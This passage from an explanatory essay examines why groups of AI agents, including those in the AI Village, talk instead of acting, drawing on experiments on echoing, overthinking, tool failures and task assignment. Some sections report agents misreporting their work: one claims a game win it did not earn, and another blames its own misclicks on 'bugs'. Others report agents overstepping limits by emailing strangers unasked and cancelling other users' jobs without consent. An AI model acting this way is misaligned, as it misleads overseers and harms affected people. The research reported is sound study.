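Rates in the three commercial settings varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on the setting, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply contracts to 58% in car sales. Models that reasoned before replying echoed almost as often as models that didn't (32.8% against 37.7%), and raising the reasoning effort from low to high made no difference. Telling the customer that it was not responsible for the hotel's success didn't eliminate echoing. On average, echoing began between the seventh and eighth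 turns. Making GPT and Claude Sonnet agents state their role in every message reduced the rate to about 9%.

The customer was much more likely than the seller to take on the other agent's role. Chat training could explain this, because it mostly has models serve people, and an agent playing the customer has to be served. Shekkizhar and colleagues mention training for human users only as a possible cause. The explanation also has to account for Llama 3.1, which echoed in only about 9% to 12% of the commercial conversations. It had presumably had chat training too, since it could follow role instructions and use tools. If chat training is responsible, how a company does it must matter a great deal.

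Echoing also differs from talk crowding out action. About 93% of the negotiations ended in a deal, and the researchers checked only those for echoing. Conversations with echoing were slightly longer, at 9.6 turns against 8.7. The customer's owner loses mainly because the agent stops bargaining for a good price, rather than because of the extra turn.

A simpler experiment casts doubt on chat training as the cause of repetitive conversations. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B so that each received only the other's latest output, with no instructions or task. They started 50 conversations with sentences from novels, news articles and other sources. In each conversation, each model wrote 25 outputs of at most 50 tokens.

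In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models fell into a loop before the end. One conversation began with train stations, moved on to coffee shops, and then became a list of errands, starting with "I like to go to the local pharmacy" and continuing with the post office, the library and the bank. Once a phrase started to repeat, both models usually kept using it until the experiment stopped.

The names indicate that both were base models, without chat training. Mistral's version has "Base" in its name, and the Llama version lacks the "chat" label that Meta gave its conversational one. Rewards for agreeable replies therefore can't have caused these loops. A more likely cause is that base models learn to continue text, and the natural continuation of a repetitive list is another item. The set-up made this worse because neither model received more than the last 50 or so tokens, too few to show how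 long the loop had lasted.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a similar tendency to copy in a game where a model presses buttons that give different rewards. They filled the game's history with repeated presses of one button. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 then chose that button 96% of the time, even when the history contained a better one. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time. The researchers attribute the habit to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. Reinforcement learning on the game reduced the small model's copying from 70% to 35% of choices when the history contained at most ten repetitions.

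Chat training may still influence what chatbots repeat. Anthropic's two shop agents spent their night exchanging congratulations, whereas the base models listed errands. But nobody has run the Maiti experiment with the chat versions of the same two models, so it is unknown whether chat training makes loops more or less common. An exchange of thanks or goodbyes can also continue simply because the harness keeps prompting the agents for another turn.

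### Planning in place of acting, without a group

Even an agent working alone can plan when it should act. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, had 19 models work alone on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. They describe three kinds of overthinking: some agents kept extending a plan without carrying it out, some requested a series of actions at once without waiting for the result of the first, and some gave up because they predicted failure without running a test.

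Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 3,900 runs for these faults on a scale from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the repair had worked. Reasoning models, which are trained further to work through problems step by step, averaged 3.5, and other models averaged 2.2. For each additional point, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 lower among the others. This doesn't prove that planning caused the failures, since a model that understands the software poorly may both plan more and fail more. Smaller models did overthink more, and Cuadron and colleagues suspect this is because they struggle to make sense of what their tools return.

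The results only partly support the view that chat training is to blame. They show that agents can plan instead of acting even without an audience. But reasoning models overthought more than ordinary chatbots, which suggests that training in long chains of thought caused some of the overthinking.

The way a model requests its tools may also matter. OpenAI's o1 originally had to write its tool requests as ordinary text. When Cuadron and colleagues let it use the built-in function for tool calls, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and the share of faults it repaired rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. On another test the same change produced a much smaller gain, from 36% to 41%, so they doubt that the function alone explains the improvement. Still, o1 became far more active without any change to its training.

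Setting o1 to low effort didn't help by itself, since its overthinking score was higher (2.77 against 2.43) and its success rate fell to 21.0%. But running the low-effort version twice and keeping the attempt with less overthinking repaired 27.3% of the faults for $800, close to the 29.1% that the high-effort version repaired for $1,400.

Schmied and colleagues measured a more basic problem, in which a model can work out the right action and then take a different one. They gave the largest Gemma 2 model a game with ten buttons and a rule for choosing between them. The rule adds a bonus to each button's average payout, with a larger bonus for buttons that have been pressed fewer times. An untried button has an infinite bonus, so the player has to try every button before repeating one. The model had to write out the rule, calculate the values and then press a button.

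The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When the calculation was correct, however, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In one answer, it wrote that the untried buttons had infinite values and deserved high priority, then pressed the green button, which it had already pressed seven times.

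This resembles Hall's constitution writers, who warned against getting stuck in process and then carried on with it. It also weakens the case that more planning would help, since a correct plan led to the correct action only about a fifth of the time. But the model pressed a button on every turn, so it failed by choosing the wrong action rather than by talking instead of acting.

Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models with rewards from the game to test whether task training helps. Both then earned rewards closer to those of the ideal strategy, and the share of available buttons that the smallest one tried rose by 12 percentage points. The smallest model's average result at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent also rose from 0.15 to 0.75, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The researchers conclude that the training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. Their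 evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the largest model, trained only the smaller ones and did not measure it again after training.

The same experiments show why rewarding a model for results need not make it terse. Without written reasoning, the trained model barely matched an untrained one that was allowed to reason. Raising the limit on reasoning from 256 to 512 tokens improved play further. Once the reward depended on how well it played, the model learned to use the extra text to make better choices.

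### Why the same models act when they are alone

The main objection to the chat-training view is that models with the same training often act readily when they work alone. Codex can make hundreds of tool calls before it writes its closing message, and o1 repaired nearly half of the software faults once it had a convenient way to call tools. If chat training had taught these models to prefer talk in general, it should have held them back in these cases too.

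Defenders of the view can reply that task training has taught models to act, but mostly when working alone. A coding agent practises with files, commands and tests, and its reward depends on whether the tests pass. A group chat looks more like the conversations in chat training, so the habits models learned there may return. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) supports the claim that models practised mostly alone, at least as of summer 2025. Many multi-agent systems relied on elaborate prompts to coordinate their agents. For Claude's research tool, for instance, Anthropic had specified the agents' roles and how many to start for a given task. Epoch AI expected that within one or two years companies would train models to coordinate, so models released in 2026 may already have had some of this training.

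The reply is plausible, but the contrast between solitary and group work has simpler explanations. A solitary agent has nobody to write to. The Codex harness also stops after a message without a tool call, so the agent can't fill a run with messages as a Village agent can. A fair test would compare the same model in the same group and harness before and after chat training, or before and after training in teamwork, but none of these experiments does that. Until one does, chat training explains the tone of the messages and the readiness to reply better than it explains the amount of work left undone.

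### Training agents to reach a goal with less talk

Training for conversations between agents can also account for how much the agents say, as CollabLLM did for conversations with a user. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to negotiate and settle conflicting preferences. In their method, TACT, a larger model proposes two alternatives to a message the small model has written, one with the same intention in fewer words and one with a different approach, such as accepting the partner's condition. The software then generates the partner's reply to each version. It selects an alternative according to how much the exchange supports the goal per token, and training moves the small model towards that alternative.

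The table compares the trained model with the original and with the original instructed to be concise. The two benchmarks, SOTOPIA and AgentSense, consist of conversations between two agents with social goals. Token counts cover only the tested agent, while turn and message counts also include its partner.

| Measure | Original | Told to be concise | TACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA: goal score | 4.33 | 4.69 | 5.61 |
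| SOTOPIA: tokens | 300 | 235 | 281 |
| SOTOPIA: turns | 13.06 | 13.04 | 14.22 |
| AgentSense: goals achieved | 48.4% | 45.2% | 54.2% |
| AgentSense: tokens | 900 | 622 | 790 |
| AgentSense: messages | 14.25 | 9.92 | 12.47 |

TACT reached more goals with fewer tokens on both benchmarks, but it took more turns on SOTOPIA. Writing shorter messages and sending fewer of them are evidently separate skills. When Gong and colleagues trained on only one kind of alternative, training on shorter wording led to fewer tokens (250 against 311), and training on changes of approach led to fewer turns (13.0 against 14.6). Training on changes of approach would help more in a harness that gives agents a fixed number of turns.

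The instruction to be concise reduced token use the most, but it also lowered the share of goals achieved on AgentSense, apparently because some of the words it removed were useful. TACT avoided that loss because its training checked how a partner responded before favouring a shorter message. Still, both benchmarks consist entirely of conversation, and an AI judge rated success on SOTOPIA. The agents had no files to edit or rooms to book, so the experiment could not test whether they would use the saved turns to act.

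## The view that agents talk because acting is hard for them

Actions fail far more often than messages do, so an agent that keeps failing at the task may turn to messaging the rest of the group, which still works. If this is right, the amount of talk should fall as models get better at using computers.

Small failure rates add up quickly. Suppose that publishing the quiz night's web page takes ten steps, such as logging in, uploading a picture and pressing "Publish". If each step works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the agent completes all ten with probability *p*¹⁰. The last column of the table shows the result when the agent can retry each failed step once, which raises each step's chance of success to 1 − (1 − *p*)².

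| Reliability of each step | All ten succeed, one try each | All ten succeed, up to two tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 98% | 82% | more than 99% |

A second try helps this much only if the agent notices the failure and does something different. The models in *Programming with Pixels* (2025), which worked on software tasks in a code editor, often did neither. They tended to repeat failed actions unchanged, and when the researchers deliberately blocked an action, the models carried on as if it had worked, although the screenshot showed no change.

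Those agents responded to failure with more actions rather than talk, but they worked alone and had nobody to write to. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that small models may move away from acting after repeated failures, retreating into their own reasoning and disregarding what their tools return, though the researchers say this needs further study. Failure can also lead to talk more directly, because an agent can report the error and its colleagues can reply.

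### Three obstacles

An agent can be unable to act because it lacks the right tool, uses a tool badly, or isn't allowed to use one. Suppose an agent has to hire a room for a quiz night. If the venue takes bookings only by phone, an agent without a phone can't book. If there is a booking website, the agent may click on the wrong date. Even if it picks the right date, it may have no card to pay the deposit or no authority to sign for the room.

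The group chat may look the same in all three cases, with a series of messages about the booking and no booking, but the remedies differ. If the agents lack a tool, a developer can add it. If they use the tool badly, the remedy is a better model or an easier interface. If they lack permission, whoever is responsible for them has to grant it, and a more capable model would still need it.

### Tool failures in the AI Village

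In May 2025, just after the charity drive, a tool failure in the AI Village led to a lot of talk. AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal* describes how GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude spent nearly an hour of Day 39 testing whether they could open files that o3 had shared. They reported the same "404" error, the code for a missing page, about 30 times. o3 solved the problem for GPT-4.1 and Claude by manually adding them as editors. Gemini then got the same error from the folder for the next project, which led to more than 50 further messages.

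The first report was useful because o3 learned from it that the link didn't work. The broken link doesn't explain why the agents sent the other 29. It also didn't stop all work, since Gemini contributed slogans through the chat and Claude copied them into the project plan. The document tools also worked well enough on Day 40 for the agents to produce more paperwork, including four folders and a task-assignment sheet that o3 set up and an agenda that Claude wrote for a kickoff meeting.

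This case supports the view less than it first appears to, because the files were mostly for coordination. On Day 43 a member of the team told the agents that at least three of the four were usually writing Google Docs, and usually getting stuck when they tried to share them. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, he advised them to use the chat and their own memories instead. If the agents had been turning to whatever worked, they would already have been doing this. But they had chosen a form of talk that was about as hard for them as acting. That August, GPT-5 likewise spent one and a half of the five days of the games competition making a scoresheet and trying to share it.

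Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product during the merchandise competition of June and July 2025. It blamed an unresponsive "Publish" button, a paint program that kept opening and a glitch in Gmail. AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is Gemini's own account, with corrections by the Village team. The team attributes most of the "bugs" to Gemini misclicking and filling in fields wrongly, although its terminal had a real fault at one point.

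On Day 99, Gemini published an online appeal for help as a "trapped AI". This fits the view well, since Gemini could publish an article when it couldn't list a T-shirt. It had also emailed the helpdesk, but it ignored the reply. But for much of the two weeks it kept clicking in the wrong places, so failure led mainly to more failed actions rather than talk. It eventually listed a T-shirt with five days left and made a $22 profit on four orders.

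The same model was still running in 2026 and by then believed that a hostile intelligence was attacking its system. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that other agents talked it out of this belief in nine minutes. A week later its memory still contained the correction and it was pursuing the Village's goals again, but it was no better at them because it still mostly misclicked.

A clearer sign of drift comes from November 2026. The profile on AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page describes the model failing four times in a row to add code to a shared project, after which the project's leaders made it work with a newer model. Its later sessions include five within an hour titled "Proactive MR Review", meaning that it was reviewing proposed code changes. It may have moved from making changes to commenting on them because its own had failed. But reviews can be useful, and the titles don't show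 whether these were.

Binksmith reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that Grok 4, which joined in the summer of 2025, often couldn't move the mouse or type because it struggled to write its tool requests in the format the harness needed. The team eventually retired it for this reason. The view predicts that Grok 4 would have written more to the other agents as a result, but Binksmith does not report that it did.

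Models still make formatting errors, but the errors now hurt their performance much less. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) compared mouse and keyboard commands in the styles that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are used to. Claude Opus 5.5 made 92 errors per 1,000 calls with the OpenAI style and 48 with the Anthropic style, but its scores with the two styles differed by less than one point. GPT-5.4 made 10 errors per 1,000 calls with the OpenAI style and 41 with the Anthropic style, and scored two points lower with the latter.

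### From spring to winter 2025

Tekofsky reports that the Village's agents in spring 2025 gave up easily or abandoned their goals to work on spreadsheets, while those of the following winter mostly stayed on task and persisted after setbacks. The newer models were also better at using a computer, so the change fits the view that trouble with tools causes talk.

But much else changed over the same months. The Village ran more agents for more hours each day, and viewers could no longer write in the chat, which removed a source of both advice and distraction. The goals were different. The team had also revised the agents' guidance and added DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses its computer only through typed commands and so doesn't have to click buttons. And the newer models had improved at many things besides clicking.

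Agents that pursued the same goal at the same time make a better comparison. In a chess tournament late in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. When the agents built a digital museum, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made eight. Tekofsky attributes the difference to Opus 4.5's more reliable and effective actions. However, these figures count only finished work, and Opus 4.5 may have written as many messages as the older model.

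### The same tasks with different tools

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of the tools. Several research groups have given agents the same tasks both through a graphical interface, with screenshots and a mouse, and through direct access, with typed commands or calls to a program's functions. *Programming with Pixels* did this for software work and *PPT-Eval* (2026) for PowerPoint. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 440 desktop tasks, with the same goals, starting states and checks for both interfaces. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) used four visual tasks, such as finding a destination in a building with the help of a guide.

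| Experiment | Model | Graphical interface | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Programming with Pixels* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.2% | 46.8% |
| *PPT-Eval* | Three models (direct access: Claude Opus 4.5 only) | 39–45% | 62% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, destination task | Gemini Flash | 63.4% | 67.4% |

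The figures are success rates, except for the *Programming with Pixels* score, which averages several measures. In that paper, agents with direct access could still use the screen. The *PPT-Eval* range covers three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, while the 62% is for Opus 4.5 alone in a different harness. The tools may therefore not account for the whole gap.

Agents with direct access did much worse in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues because many of the necessary tools were missing. The agents had to use a prepared set of commands and could not write code to get around its gaps. The set could satisfy only 37.6% of the items that the tests checked. GPT-5.5, the best model with direct access, passed 48.2% of the tasks. In a sample of its failures, 93.8% came from missing or faulty commands. After the researchers repaired the set, GPT-5.5 passed 69.3% of the tasks. They used the tests'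 requirements to decide what to repair, so 69.3% is an upper limit.

GPT-5.4 failed in a different way when it used the graphical interface. It had the controls it needed, so adding tools would not have been the obvious fix. In 61.3% of the sampled failures, it got the sequence of operations wrong or left it incomplete. In the rest, it could not find or reach the right control.

Other results depend on the tasks and the tools available. In *MCPWorld* (2025), agents completed 70.7% of tasks with the graphical interface, 53.2% with direct access and 75.1% with both. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that agents using typed commands on phones beat agents using the screen by 27 to 47 percentage points, in about half as many steps. But the researchers picked tasks that favour commands, and the two groups of agents ran on different models.

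The Village's early agents had to work through one of the weakest interfaces available to them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists graphical interfaces as an obstacle to basic tasks in the Village. It also cites tests in which the longest tasks agents could manage by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than the longest they could manage through text. By November 2026 this gap had narrowed greatly. Aggarwal and Welleck found that results with the two interfaces were within four points of each other on all four of their tasks, and they conclude that the strongest agents now do about as well with either. Trouble with graphical interfaces is therefore a poor explanation for talk among the newest models.

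None of these experiments measured talk. The agents worked alone, and the researchers recorded success, time or the number of steps. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring it, reporting that in 95.4% of failed runs the agents had not correctly updated tools such as the calendar or email, often after writing something plausible. But the test checks the state of those tools, so a run that leaves them wrong will usually fail whatever the cause.

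The best evidence that easier action reduces planning is still that o1's overthinking score fell by more than half when Cuadron and colleagues gave it built-in tool calls. To test the view on a group, researchers could give the same agents the same goal twice, once with only a screen and once with reliable commands, and compare how many messages they send. This seems feasible because the experiments above already match tasks across interfaces.

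### Talk when the tools worked

In the games competition of August 2025, seven agents used the same awkward interface and won no games, but they reacted to failure differently. GPT-5 kept playing Minesweeper all week, with moves that Binksmith judged about as good as random. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games and left most of them after declaring them broken. Claude Opus 4.1 clicked on mismatched tiles in Mahjong Solitaire and then announced that it had won. In that case a message did replace an action that wasn't working, but the other agents mostly persisted or tried a different game.

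o3 is the hardest case for the view, because it could use its tools. On the first day the team reminded it of the goal. It played one session of 2048, a puzzle that needs only the four arrow keys, and said it would continue. Then it spent the rest of the week looking for a spreadsheet that probably never existed. Binksmith suggests that o3 was acting on old to-do items, which it had left in its memory when it added the new goal.

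In May 2025, GPT-4.1 sent repetitive status updates while the agents were writing an interactive story, a task that hardly needed tools because they could do it in the chat. GPT-4.1 drafted long scenes, but a viewer had to tell it repeatedly to stop repeating its status and work on the story. Failing tools can't explain those updates, since writing text is what language models do most reliably.

The agents behind the Global Data Mosaic expanded their plan within minutes, before they had any trouble sharing a form, so that trouble didn't cause the expansion. Good tools also don't guarantee useful work, because groups of well-equipped coding agents can act a great deal and still get few of their changes accepted. Tool failures can lengthen an exchange once it has begun, as on Day 39, but agents also start such exchanges without them.

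### Permission to act

Some agents may have kept planning because they weren't allowed to do anything else. When o3 tried to open a merchandise store, it ran into CAPTCHAs, and the agents needed a team member's details to get through identity checks. For the story event in 2025, o3 found three venues that cost between $460 and $920 and proposed to charge "the shared Agent Village credit card", which did not exist. Even if the agents had been better at using a computer, they could not have paid for a room, so they could only compare venues, look for free ones or ask someone for money.

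The agents at the June 2026 event got a room within hours, probably in part because a human organiser could sign for it. But the models were also newer, and they didn't have to search for venues because she offered some, so comparing the two events doesn't show how much her ability to sign mattered.

Contacting strangers is a different problem, because the agents could do it and at first nobody stopped them. In late 2025, Claude agents tried to send roughly 300 promotional emails, but only dozens got through because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist. That December, agents also sent unsolicited thank-you emails as "acts of kindness", which some recipients considered spam. The team then told the agents not to write to people who hadn't contacted them, and this restriction still applied during the 2026 fundraiser.

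There is a good case for such limits even if they leave agents with more time to talk. Willison (2026), a software developer, argues that people running these experiments should keep a human involved in any action that affects people outside the experiment. He points out that one of the thank-you emails infuriated the programmer Rob Pike. But if a person has to approve each email, the agent must request approval and wait, and it needs other work in the meantime.

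## The view that no agent knows who should act

An agent can have working tools and permission to use them and still not know whether a job is its own. During the AI Village's election, for example, no agent published the ballot form that GPT-5 had prepared, possibly because each expected another to do it. On this view, agents talk because they have to settle who does what before they can start the task. If so, assigning each job to a specific agent should reduce the talk.

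According to Anthropic, agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and result. They tend to have trouble when they interact as long-lived peers and none of them is clearly in charge.

### Why identical agents need a tie-breaker

Many groups consist of copies of one model with nearly the same prompt. Suppose two copies are organising a quiz night and both read a list with "book the room" at the top. Both may decide that this is the most urgent job and book a room, or each may assume that the other has already started on it, leaving the quiz without one. Among people, differences in skills, habits and seniority often settle who should do a job before anyone asks, but two copies of a model differ only in what the harness puts in their prompts and in the randomness in how they generate text.

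Talking doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If both copies had exactly the same prompt and generated text without randomness, they would send each other the same message at the same moment, and then the same reply. Both would say "I'll take the room", or both would say "You take it", so they need something that tells them apart.

Chance can do this, but it is slow in a larger group. Suppose each agent claims the job with probability 1/2 in every round, and the group settles the matter once exactly one agent claims it. Two agents succeed in half of all rounds, so they need two rounds on average. Five agents succeed in about 16% of rounds (5/32) and need 6.4 rounds on average. If the five agents knew the group's size and each claimed with probability 1/5, they would succeed in about 41% of rounds and need 2.4.

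Agents don't need to discuss who takes the next job if a rule assigns it to the free agent with the lowest number. A harness can also determine who acts by giving agents turns one after another, so that each sees the earlier claims, or by accepting only the first claim it receives.

### The volunteer's dilemma

A job can also go undone because acting has a cost and it doesn't matter who acts. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* players decides, without consulting the others, whether to act or wait. If at least one acts, every player receives a benefit *b*; otherwise, nobody receives anything. Each player who acts bears a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*.

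A player who acts is certain to end up with *b* − *c*. A player who waits receives *b* unless all the others wait too. If each player waits with probability *q*, the other *n* − 1 all wait with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹, so waiting is worth *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹) on average. Identical players can't arrange for one of them in particular to act, so they all choose at random with the same *q*. They are willing to leave the choice to chance only if acting and waiting are worth the same:

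*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), and therefore *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The chance that nobody acts is *q*ⁿ, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table gives rounded results for a cost of one fifth of the benefit.

| Players | Chance that a given player acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 33% | 51% |

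The chance that nobody does the job rises toward 20% as the group grows. But the opposite failure is more common at every size shown. More than half the time, two or more players act, which in a group of agents would mean duplicated work. The game also has solutions in which one particular player acts and the others wait. These avoid both failures, but the players need a way to pick who acts, such as assigning the job.

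The analogy with agents is weak in several ways. An agent may lose nothing by acting, because its owner pays for the tokens and it doesn't get tired. If so, *c* = 0, and the formula predicts that every agent acts and the job always gets done. That would explain duplicated claims but not waiting. Diekmann's players choose once and in silence, whereas agents can exchange messages for hours. Nothing suggests that language models calculate such probabilities before deciding whether to book a room.

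An agent may still hold back for reasons other than effort, such as the risk of overwriting another agent's file or instructions to stay within its own part of the work. The analogy fits best when the agent acts for a particular person, because helping the group may then mean giving up something that person wants.

### Coding teams with and without assigned work

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this view most directly in March 2026, when they compared preassigned and self-assigned work in coding teams. Each team had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and built a mathematics library, a program for analysing sales data, or a library for drawing images. Each project had 20 subtasks, and each subtask was to write one short function in its own file, with tests supplied in advance.

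The researchers varied how much the subtasks depended on each other. In the parallel version, 18 of the 20 were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each needed the one before it, and the other ten were independent. In the serial version, the chain had 16 links. The chains limit how much a team can speed up the work, however well it coordinates. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work can be divided among *s* agents, the team can finish at most 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast as one agent. For five agents, the limit is about 3.6 times in the parallel version, 1.7 in the mixed one and 1.2 in the serial one.

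In the preassigned teams, a program assigned each chain of subtasks to a single agent. In both kinds of team, all agents took their turns at the same time, and before each round the harness showed them a list of every subtask's status and owner.

| Measure | Preassigned | Self-assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed (one agent = 1) | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median excess of token cost over speed | 0.02 | 1.17 |
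| Median gap between slowest and average agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |
| Reruns because a team ran out of rounds | 0 | 91 |

A speed of 0.88 means the median self-assigned team took about 14% longer than a single agent. Teams that divided the work themselves also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which agents tried to work on the same subtask or discussed what to do next. Larger teams sent more messages. The excess in the third row is the team's token use divided by a single agent's, minus the team's speed. A team that used three times the tokens and finished twice as fast would have an excess of 1. In self-assigned teams, token use grew with the number of agents but speed did not.

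The comparison probably overstates how well the self-assigned teams did. When a team ran out of rounds, the researchers repeated the run up to twice and left out the failed attempt. GPT-5.2 accounted for 60 of the 91 reruns, Claude for 26 and Gemini for five.

In the first round of one run, all three agents of a Gemini team claimed the same subtask, a function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. The list of owners couldn't prevent this, because it showed no owner when the three made their claims. The agents could have used the names the harness gave them, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, to break the tie, but they didn't. In self-assigned teams, agents also overwrote each other's files and started on functions before the ones they depended on were ready.

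The gap between the two kinds of team was especially large in the parallel version. This fits the view, because agents with many open subtasks have more to settle about who does what. But a team also has more speed to lose there, since its maximum speed is higher.

Besides telling each agent what to do, preassignment kept each chain with one agent, which could work through it without waiting for another agent or learning how that agent had written the previous function. Some of the advantage may therefore come from dividing the work sensibly, and a team with clear but badly chosen assignments might have done much worse.

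The self-assigned teams lost less time to slow members. In each round, their slowest agent took 1.42 seconds longer than the average, compared with 2.64 seconds in preassigned teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues explain that agents without fixed assignments can pick up work that a slow teammate hasn't reached. The gap may also be smaller partly because agents that only exchange brief messages all finish quickly. The advantage was too small to make up for the time lost elsewhere, but it could matter more in a group where one agent can hold up the others for hours.

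### Idle agents that knew whose job it was

The most obviously wasteful run, by a Gemini team working on a mixed project, is weak evidence for this view. In that run, 45% of replies contributed nothing. One agent said it was idle, offered to take over some of Dev1's pending subtasks, and congratulated Dev1 each time Dev1 finished one. In round 57 it said it would stand by and "cheer them on".

This agent repeatedly stated that the remaining subtasks belonged to Dev1, so it was not uncertain about who should act. It had no work of its own left, but the harness kept giving it turns. If those subtasks each depended on the one before, a second agent could hardly have sped them up, so the messages wasted tokens without displacing any action.

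Clear assignments can even produce this kind of talk. In the serial version, preassigned teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. Every agent knew its subtasks, but most of the work was in one chain assigned to one agent, so the others could do little except comment.

Ownership can cause waiting in self-assigned teams too. In a team of four Claude agents, an agent called Dev3 reported in 13 consecutive rounds that it was "still blocked on task-5 (Dev3)", although the code for the next 11 subtasks was ready. The name in brackets may be the subtask's owner, in which case Dev3 was waiting for itself, or it may only be a signature, in which case another agent was delaying the team. The team had agreed on an owner for the subtask, but apparently had no way to reassign it when it stalled.

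### Agents that share a resource but serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different user and draw on the same limited resource. The agents had no shared goal, so the results apply only partly to groups like the AI Village. But their situation fits the volunteer's dilemma better than those groups do, because an agent that gives way leaves its user worse off.

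The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings. It used up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. In each setting, the researchers compared a team whose members could exchange messages with a single agent that served every user. The table gives the results for Opus 5.

| Setting | Measure | Team against single agent | What helped the team |
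|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget for computing jobs | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 30% against 64% | A lead |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, relative to the best possible | 81% against 92% | A stated order of priority |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% against 84.3% | Firm instructions to book |
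| Group orders and bookings | Orders that respect one user's request | About half the single agent's rate | Making agents read their messages before ordering |

The budget setting is the closest to the volunteer's dilemma. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens overnight, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically. One researcher says Friday would be fine for her work, while another needs his results for a paper. Any agent can cancel any job. If no agent cancels any, the jobs use up the budget and many never finish.

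A smaller share of agents took part as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents attempted an action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Large teams also stopped early. In 96% of runs with 16 GPT-5.6-terra agents, no agent attempted anything in the last third of the night. These figures show that teams stalled, but not that talk crowded out action, because the inactive agents may have been exchanging messages or doing nothing. Being able to exchange messages clearly helped here, since teams without that ability reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

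Low participation may not be what lowered the scores. Ten percent of 16 agents is one or two agents, and one agent with a good plan could have cut enough jobs for everyone. The best evidence for this is that scores rose when Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own, even in versions where only the lead could change jobs and so at most one agent could act on the budget. Every version with a lead beat the leaderless team at every team size. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight also beat the single agent that served everyone.

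The lead also had better instructions than that single agent. It was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good, avoid equal shares and decide within 15 minutes, while the single agent was told to do its best for everyone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing what to cut rather than who should cut it.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A group can thus escape the dilemma when one agent takes charge, but the person whose job it cancels may object.

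### A lead without a decision

The code-merging experiment separates the effect of having a lead from the effect of having a plan. Four agents each had a change to repair, test and merge before a deadline. In the hardest scenario, the tests needed 130 minutes on the only test machine, but the agents had 105. Every agent knew from its notes that the least critical change should be delayed, but not which change that was. Each agent had heard only from its own user, who wanted that agent's change merged.

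| Version of the team, hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent serving all four users | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Team told the order, with the last change to drop out | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead told the order | 45% | 67% |
| Team and lead told the order, with the last change to drop out | 95% | 96% |

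Adding a lead without guidance made results worse in both models. With Opus 5, even a team whose lead knew the order did much worse than a team that knew the order and had no lead. Teams did well when they knew the order and, in most versions, when they also knew that the last change was out. Most of the versions with a stated order ran only about five times per scenario, so the differences between the good results may not be meaningful.

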